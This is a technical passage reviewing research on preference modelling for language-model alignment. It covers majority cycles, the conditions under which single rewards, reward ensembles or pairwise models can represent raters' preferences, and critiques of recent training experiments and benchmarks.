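A general pairwise model can match every proportion only if its form is flexible enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a test with four responses per prompt, where three beat one another in a cycle and the fourth beats all three. The paper reports that a pairwise model that represented each response as a two-dimensional vector failed to learn the cycle.

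A two-dimensional model of this kind predicts that i beats j when j's vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. If three responses form a cycle, their vectors must surround the origin. A fourth response can beat all three only if their vectors lie on the same side of a line through the origin, which is impossible if they surround it. A model with more dimensions can represent both the cycle and a fourth response that beats all three.

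### When one reward can represent the majorities

A less demanding goal is to reproduce only which response the majority prefers in each pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward function captures the pooled preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of raters prefer y to y′. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

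Scores can't decrease at every step around a cycle and return to their starting value, so a cycle rules out a reward function. Without a cycle, the majorities put the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order reproduce the majorities. Checking every set of three responses is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. The majority between the first and third responses in the longer cycle either completes a cycle of three or lets us skip the second response, which leaves a cycle with one fewer response. Repeating this step always ends with a cycle of three.

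This condition is weak stochastic transitivity, so a row of the table meets it if the row has no majority cycle, whether or not it lies in the polytope. A reward function can therefore capture 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, even though no ensemble can match those proportions. An ensemble can exactly match 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which a reward function can't capture.

Even when a suitable reward function exists, standard training may not find it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters hold 1≻2≻3 and three hold 3≻1≻2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two. But response 1's win proportions add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for response 3, because all five raters prefer response 1 to response 2. Bradley–Terry therefore gives response 1 the highest score and predicts that about 58% of raters prefer it to response 3, when only 40% do. The raters are transitive and the majorities contain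 no cycle, so testing for either problem would not reveal this error.

### How likely majority cycles are

Liu and colleagues also prove that majority cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They assume every rater holds a ranking, so the pooled proportions always lie in the polytope. The result is therefore an argument against using a single reward. They recommend general pairwise models instead, but under their assumptions a reward ensemble could also match the proportions.

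Their first theorem on this adopts the impartial culture assumption, under which each rater's ranking is drawn at random with every ranking equally likely. With n responses and at least three raters, the probability of a majority cycle is at least

1 − c_1 e^(−c_2 n),

where c_1 and c_2 are positive constants. For three raters, the proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. The raters' majorities form a cycle in any one group with probability 1/18, independently of the other groups, so the chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. This guarantees a 95% chance of a cycle by 159 responses. With very many raters, the probability for each group is about 8.8%, and 99 responses are enough. Far fewer would do in practice, because the proof ignores cycles that involve responses from different groups.

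The second theorem allows some responses to be better than others. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ_i. A rater picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice in the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. The theorem requires all the weights to stay between two fixed limits, A and B, however many responses there are.

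Under the Luce model, a rater prefers i to j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with λ_i = e^(r_i). A single reward therefore matches every proportion in the whole population exactly, and there are no majority cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed panel of raters judges a growing number of responses, many of which must have nearly equal weights.

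Suppose three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A panel of three raters has a majority cycle about 2.5% of the time, while a panel of 101 has one less than 0.1% of the time. These cycles are real if the developer wants to represent the panel's own preferences, but if the panel is a sample from a larger public, they are sampling error, and more raters would remove them.

The guarantee can also require a very large number of responses. Suppose the largest weight is three times the smallest and there are five raters. The proof's lower bound on the chance of a cycle in a given direction is then (1/54)^5 for each group of three, or about one in 459 million. With this bound, a cycle is guaranteed to be likely only when there are billions of responses. The true probability is much higher, but the theorem doesn't show how much higher.

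Liu and colleagues acknowledge that impartial culture can be unrealistic. It is also close to a worst case for majority cycles, as the title of Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman's paper, *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, indicates. The exception is a population whose own majorities form a cycle, since larger samples then make the cycle more likely to appear. Under impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely, so every pair is tied on average and small chance variations in the sample decide the majorities. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that conditioning on nearly tied pairwise votes makes it even less likely that one option beats all the others.

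Real preferences usually produce fewer cycles than random rankings do. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009. The review concluded that Condorcet's paradox probably isn't widespread. But most elections have few candidates. The paper also cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their distance from each option. One option beat all the others in 98% of simulations with three options but in only 59% with 50. If no option beats all the others, there must be a cycle, so at least 41% of the simulations with 50 options had one. The prediction that cycles become common with many options therefore doesn't depend entirely on rankings being random.

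Data on generated images also fall between the extremes. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare four images for each prompt. They used nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. The majority preferences contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. Samples of the same size from sushi rankings and film ratings had cycles 11% and 15% of the time.

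These majority cycles must come from disagreement between designers, because Zhu and colleagues found no cycle in any individual designer's released comparisons. But this is poor evidence that the designers were transitive. Independent errors on just 5% of answers would have produced nearly 700 cycles among the 14,400 individual triples. The designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so the interface may have prevented cycles.

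Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low rates that the designers shared a weak ordering and didn't belong to factions, so a mixture of models would have nothing to recover. But factions can also produce low rates. If some designers held one ranking and the rest held its reverse, the larger group on any panel of five would decide every majority, so there would never be a cycle. A single reward could capture the majorities, but only an ensemble or a pairwise model could match the split.

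Knowing that a cycle exists is also little help in judging how much harm it does. Liu and colleagues count a cycle of 51% majorities the same way as one of 67% majorities, and leave the size of the resulting error as an open question. They also count cycles among inferior responses. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the cycle would not affect a language model trained to give the fourth.

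### Pairwise calibration

To reproduce the proportions as well as the majorities, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions. Reward function r_j has weight α_j, and the ensemble's predicted share for response y over y′ is the total weight of the rewards that score y higher:

p̂(y, y′) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(y) > r_j(y′)].

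The term in brackets is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between p̂ and the true share of raters is at most ε. The average covers prompts and pairs of responses that the original language model would produce. If ε is zero, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated.

For one prompt, a perfectly calibrated ensemble exists exactly when the proportions lie in the polytope. With three responses and S above 2, the smallest possible ε, averaged equally over the three pairs, is

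(S − 2)² / 9.

Suppose the pooled proportions preferring A to B, B to C and A to C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The smallest mean squared difference between these and any proportions that transitive raters could produce is 0.0044. For 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.018. Even if every rater had the same cycle, it would be only 0.11.

Errors as small as 0.0044 are hard to detect with few raters. Halpern and colleagues show that the measured error includes the sampling variance of the observed shares, which no ensemble can remove. With four raters per pair and true proportions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, this variance averages 0.035, about eight times the error that arises because the proportions lie outside the polytope. A good calibration score on such data is therefore weak evidence that the proportions lie inside the polytope.

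One ensemble of sufficiently flexible reward functions can also fit many prompts at once if all the proportions for each prompt lie in the polytope. Each prompt has its own mixture of rankings, and the reward functions can combine these rankings across prompts in any way that preserves the weights. Pairwise calibration alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward function represents a real person or a consistent point of view, although Halpern and colleagues describe each one as a coherent viewpoint. Suppose half of raters prefer the formal answer on each of two prompts. In one perfectly calibrated ensemble, one function scores the formal answer higher on both prompts and the other scores the casual answer higher on both. In another, one function scores the formal answer higher only on the first prompt, and the other does so only on the second.

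### How many rewards, and how hard they are to find

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known proportions. A fast method for finding ensembles could also test whether any given proportions lie in the polytope, and repeating that test on different proportions would be enough to solve the NP-hard best-ordering problem from operations research. The problem gets harder as the number of responses per prompt grows, but with only four responses a linear program finds the weights quickly.

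An approximate fit needs surprisingly few rewards. Suppose every rater is transitive, and draw k of them at random, giving each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a share p of all raters prefer the first response, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

The same upper bound holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one choice of k raters must meet it. About 1/(4ε) rewards are therefore enough for an error of ε, however many raters, prompts or responses there are. For example, 25 rewards are enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points. The same argument shows that 25 rankings can bring the average absolute difference down to 0.1, whereas the bound Almanza and colleagues proved requires 400.

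The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Nobody observes a rater's complete reward function, so Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic that trains the rewards one at a time. The resulting ensembles beat the best possible single deterministic reward on their datasets. The theorem also assumes that each rater's preferences follow a reward function. If the proportions lie outside the polytope, adding rewards can't reduce the error below the minimum set by their distance to the polytope.

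Halpern and colleagues also ask whether a calibrated ensemble must contain extreme rewards. They measure how often a reward disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and call the reward an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate plus (β + 1)√ε. If β is at least 2, the outliers' total weight is at most 1/(β − 1), and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

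This guarantee is weak when raters disagree a lot. In HelpSteer2, one of the datasets the paper uses, 74% of raters side with the majority on average, so even the best reward disagrees with a random rater about 26% of the time. No disagreement rate can exceed 100%, so β must be below 4 for anything to count as an outlier. The theorem then allows outliers to have more than a third of the total weight. A reward may also count as an outlier just because it represents a small minority.

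### What the proportions leave open

The polytope test shows whether a reward ensemble can match the pooled proportions, not whose preferences should count. If all raters are transitive, the proportions pass whatever weight each rater has. In the ensemble for 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the reward with the ranking 3≻2≻1 has a weight of 20%. Suppose 20% of raters hold that ranking and a developer counts each of their votes five times. The majorities then favour 3 over 2 and both over 1, the reverse of the original order, but the reweighted proportions still pass.

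The proportions also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. If 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, p_AB is 0.6, the same as if the strengths were reversed. Pairwise calibration likewise counts a gap between two scores as the same vote whatever its size, although the size affects training. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. Under the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where β now stands for the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely, a gap of 0.1β gives the higher-scoring one 52% of their combined probability, a gap of β gives it 73%, and a gap of 5β gives it 99%.

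Two developers with the same proportions could also reasonably train different policies. If 51% of raters prefer A to B, a language model fully optimised against one reward, without a penalty, always gives A. A model trained with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) also always gives A, because NLHF trains a model whose responses are preferred at least half the time on average against any other model's. Kim and colleagues object that the other 49% of raters then have no influence. A model that sampled a reward from a calibrated ensemble and gave the response it scored higher would give B 49% of the time.

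With three or more responses, the proportions may not determine how many raters have each response as their favourite. Two different groups of five transitive raters can produce 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, as described earlier. Response 2 is the favourite of two raters in the first group and one in the second. An ensemble based on the first group would therefore give response 2 40% of the time, and one based on the second would give it 20% of the time, although both are perfectly calibrated. NLHF would give each response a third of the time.

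The share of raters who rank a response first can't exceed its smallest pairwise proportion, because those raters prefer it to every other response. Here that limit is 40% for each response, so any two can be the favourites of at most 80% of raters, and the third must be the favourite of at least 20%. Kim and colleagues estimate the possible shares from the pairwise data and build a policy from them. To find the actual shares, researchers would have to ask raters for their favourites or for complete rankings.

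## Training experiments with one reward, several rewards and pairwise models

Reward ensembles and pairwise models can represent proportions that a single reward can't. This helps only if such proportions are common in the data and the models learn them. Several groups have trained these models and found mostly small gains over a single reward. Even a clear gain can have causes other than cycles in raters' preferences.

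### Ensembles against the best single reward

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight rewards, each starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the first reward on the share of votes on each pair. To add each further reward, they calculated the gap between the ensemble's prediction and the observed share, trained the new reward on that gap, and refit all the weights.

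The error measure was the mean squared difference between predicted and observed vote shares on new prompts. The baseline was the best possible deterministic reward, which always predicts that the majority's choice gets 100% of the vote. If a share p of voters is in the majority, the baseline's squared error on that pair is (1 − p)². Ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower error than the baseline on all four datasets, and using more than about six reduced the error little further.

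In one respect the baseline is strong, because it uses the majorities among the held-out votes, which no trained model can see. In another it is very weak. A model that predicts an even split on every pair has a squared error of (p − 1/2)², and

(p − 1/2)² − (1 − p)² = p − 3/4.

So if the average majority is below 75%, predicting 50% every time beats the best deterministic reward. Two opposite rewards with equal weights make that prediction.

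| Dataset | Pairs | Voters | Average majority | Error of an even split, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people per pair | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people per pair | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people per pair | 84% | 0.09 higher |

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an ensemble could therefore beat the baseline without learning anything about the responses. The Reddit result is better evidence, because predicting an even split for every pair would do much worse than the baseline there. But a single Bradley–Terry reward would be a fairer baseline, since it can predict 0.75 for a pair whose votes split three to one. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that matching the votes requires more than one reward.

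These datasets also can't show whether the ensembles miss any cycles. The ten voters in PersonalLLM are reward models that score each response, so an ensemble of them would match every proportion. Raters in HelpSteer2 gave scores too. MultiPref and Reddit TL;DR average only about two pairs per prompt.

Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the rewards in an ensemble differ from one another. Each reward ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings clearly differed, though less so for Reddit TL;DR. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five rewards all favoured cautious answers that differed mainly in length and emphasis. Such differences aren't good evidence of distinct groups of raters, because every reward after the first learns from the error left by the earlier ones. That error includes sampling noise, so the rewards would differ even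 if all raters had the same preferences.

### Models that score pairs

The General Preference Model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each response a vector v instead of a single score. The score for a pair is

s(i, j) = v_iᵀ W v_j, where Wᵀ = −W,

and the logistic function turns this score into p_ij. The condition on W makes the score skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the responses only changes its sign. As a result, p_ij and p_ji always add up to 1. In two dimensions, the score is largest when j's vector is a quarter turn anticlockwise from i's. Three vectors of length 1, spaced a third of a turn apart, give proportions of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 round the circle, so S is 2.11.

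The model can also improve on Bradley–Terry where there is no cycle. Vectors at 0°, 75° and 150° give 0.72 for p_12 and p_23 but 0.62 for p_13. No Bradley–Terry model fits these proportions, because they break strong stochastic transitivity. But S is 1.83, and a mixture of rankings could produce these proportions. A pairwise model may therefore predict better simply because it can fit some effects of disagreement between raters.

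*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, from May 2026, adds an ordinary reward to the pair score:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j.

The first part is meant to capture a ranking and the second part cycles. The paper trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. The figures are average accuracies over six categories of question:

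| Model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Combined model, 2 dimensions plus a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Combined model, 4 dimensions plus a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The General Preference Model beat Bradley–Terry in one of four comparisons, while the combined model did so in all four, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The benchmark has 1,865 questions, and each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Differences between models are less noisy because all of them answered the same questions, but leads this small are still uncertain. Small design choices changed scores by about as much. Letting the vectors vary in length lowered the Llama score from 70.95% to 69.98% in the two-dimensional version, but raised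 it from 70.67% to 71.25% in the four-dimensional one.

The paper emphasizes questions with several equally good answers. There are only 102 of these, and the combined model leads Bradley–Terry by two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

The second part of the score also probably doesn't represent only cycles, since that would require the vectors to average zero. In the two-dimensional Gemma version, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), a vector of length 0.53. A response can therefore lead the others by up to 0.53 on average, where the largest possible lead in a single comparison is 1. So this part of the score includes another ranking.

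### Where the cycles came from

To test whether these models can learn cycles, the researchers built their own cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They chose three responses and compared each pair on a different quality, so that A beat B on one, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* took this method from earlier work on the General Preference Model.

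In the version with a fourth response that beats the other three, accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was best, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. A single reward could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. The experiment confirms that pairwise models can learn a cycle that was deliberately put in the data.

The 80,000 training pairs used for the RewardBench 2 results are a mix of human preferences and automatically generated data. Each record compares only two responses, so no single record can contain a cycle.

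### Gains after training a language model

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also trained language models with the preference models, using GPT models as judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the best language model had a win rate of 46.8% with the combined preference model built on Gemma, compared with 40.9% with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% with the General Preference Model.

These gains are larger, but the training method that produced the 46.8% gives little weight to the cyclic part of the score. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third and final round. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule raised the peak win rate to 44.75%, 1.75 points more than with full weight on the cyclic part throughout. Cycles are an unlikely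 explanation for a result that improved when training used less of the cyclic part.

The update rule reduces the role of cycles further. In each round, every response gets a single number, its average chance of beating a sample of the current language model's responses. Koriyama and Liang (2026) analyse two related methods in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* and prove that, when the non-transitive part of the preferences is small, the first round nearly matches ordinary training on one reward, which is each response's average advantage over the original model's responses. The non-transitive part starts to matter in the second round.

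### Predicting matches between players

The clearest gain in prediction comes from matches between players, where there are no raters. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) fitted a table of skew-symmetric scores for all pairs of players. To prevent overfitting, they limited the sum of the table's singular values, which favours tables that a few dimensions can describe. They then used the fitted table to predict the 30% of matches they had set aside.

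In professional matches of the video game StarCraft II, the model predicted 76.6% of results correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In men's professional tennis, Bradley–Terry was slightly more accurate, at 65.8% compared with 65.2%. Extra flexibility can evidently reduce accuracy slightly when one ranking describes the data well.

Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players' choices of units and strategies create rock-paper-scissors relationships, which is plausible. But their model ignores the dates of the matches. If A beats B one year, B beats C the next and C beats A the year after, changes in the players' skills could explain the cycle.

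They also report that 70% of all triples of players violate strong stochastic transitivity according to the fitted model. About 75% would violate it if every proportion were random. Only 1.9% of pairs had ever played each other, so nearly all of the proportions behind the 70% are predictions. The 70% is not an estimate of how common cycles are.

Lee and Chen mention crowdsourced comparisons as a possible application, but leave differences between raters to future work.

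### Cleaning the labels and keeping one reward

Liu and colleagues instead kept the single Bradley–Terry score in Skywork-Reward-V2 and changed the training data. They expect cycles to arise from near ties, questions with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators who disagree. They say labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model should be "corrected or down-weighted" before training.

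People first check labels using search engines and other tools, and the researchers train a "gold" reward model on the checked labels. For millions of further pairs, they keep a label if it matches the gold model's ranking and the ranking from either a second reward model or a panel of language models. This left 26 million of the original 40 million pairs. An experimental version also uses discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

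The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. On RewardBench 2, the new model scored 84.1%, while the same team's previous model of that size, which was trained on the 80,000 pairs, scored 71.8%. Better and more plentiful data therefore added about 12 points, while adding a cyclic part in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added about one.

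One of the seven benchmarks consists of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The new model agreed with 77.3% of them, up from 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Single rewards had evidently been performing far below their limit, so a slightly better score from a pairwise model is weak evidence of what a single reward can't do.

Liu and colleagues didn't count cycles, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from removing them. Most of it probably came from fixing ordinary mistakes. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. The gain also depended on human guidance. In a test on an earlier version of the data, the average score after eight rounds was 72.2% with the original labels, 79.0% with filtered labels and 83.0% with reversed labels added. Without human labels to guide the filtering, the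 score stayed below 75%.

But some of the labels that the process treats as errors probably reflect real disagreement. On subjective questions, people working without language-model tools matched the checked label only 76% of the time. Annotators also had to follow written criteria for each pair, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may not fully capture minority preferences. Their case for cleaning is strongest for questions with a correct answer, which they estimate make up about three quarters of the pairs.

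### Which comparison would identify the cause

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model picks the preferred response. Accuracy can't show whether raters are transitive. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of model could reach on individual votes for the four examples from the previous section.

| p_12, p_23, p_13 | In the polytope? | One reward | Reward ensemble | Pairwise model |
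|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | Yes | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Yes | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | No | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | No | 60% | 80% | 80% |

A pairwise model can beat a single reward wherever the majorities form a cycle, including the second row, where disagreement alone can explain the cycle. But it can never beat a large enough ensemble on accuracy, however many responses there are, because David McGarvey showed in 1953 that transitive voters can produce any pattern of majorities. Two rankings are enough to make i beat j. One has i first, j second and the others after them, and the other has the others first in reverse order, then i, then j. Both rankings put i above j, and they cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for every pair gives the whole pattern.

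A more useful experiment would compare the proportions predicted by a reward ensemble and an unrestricted pairwise model on triples in which raters have judged all three pairs. For some triples, the researchers would train both models on two pairs and hold back the third. If p_12 and p_23 are both 0.9, an ensemble that fits them must predict at least 0.8 for p_13. If the true value is 0.6, the ensemble's squared error is at least 0.04. A pairwise model can predict 0.6 if it has learned from other triples when to expect such a drop. If it predicts exactly 0.6, about 150 independent judgments on held-back pairs like this one would usually be enough to detect the difference between the models.

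None of the experiments above made this comparison. Almanza and colleagues came closest when they compared mixtures of rankings with the blade-chest model, which is also skew-symmetric. The blade-chest model didn't predict clearly better than the mixtures.

If the ensemble predicted as well as the pairwise model, and both beat a single Bradley–Terry reward, disagreement between raters would be enough to explain the improvement. If the pairwise model beat the ensemble, the researchers would still have to rule out other causes.

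The pairwise model might do better only because it is easier to train or has more capacity. Building both models on the same base, with a similar number of parameters, would help control for this. The researchers could also simulate votes from the fitted ensemble and retrain both models on them. Any lead the pairwise model kept couldn't be due to cycles in individual voters' preferences, since every simulated voter has a ranking.

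Position bias could also give pairwise models an advantage. A skew-symmetric score doesn't depend on the order of the responses, but the model will still learn the bias as a preference if one response in a pair always came first. Some other pairwise models read both responses together and can learn the effect of order directly. Balancing the display order during training and testing would remove this advantage.

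Unequal error is harder to rule out because it can give the pairwise model a real advantage in prediction. Telling it apart from cycles usually requires repeating questions to the same raters.
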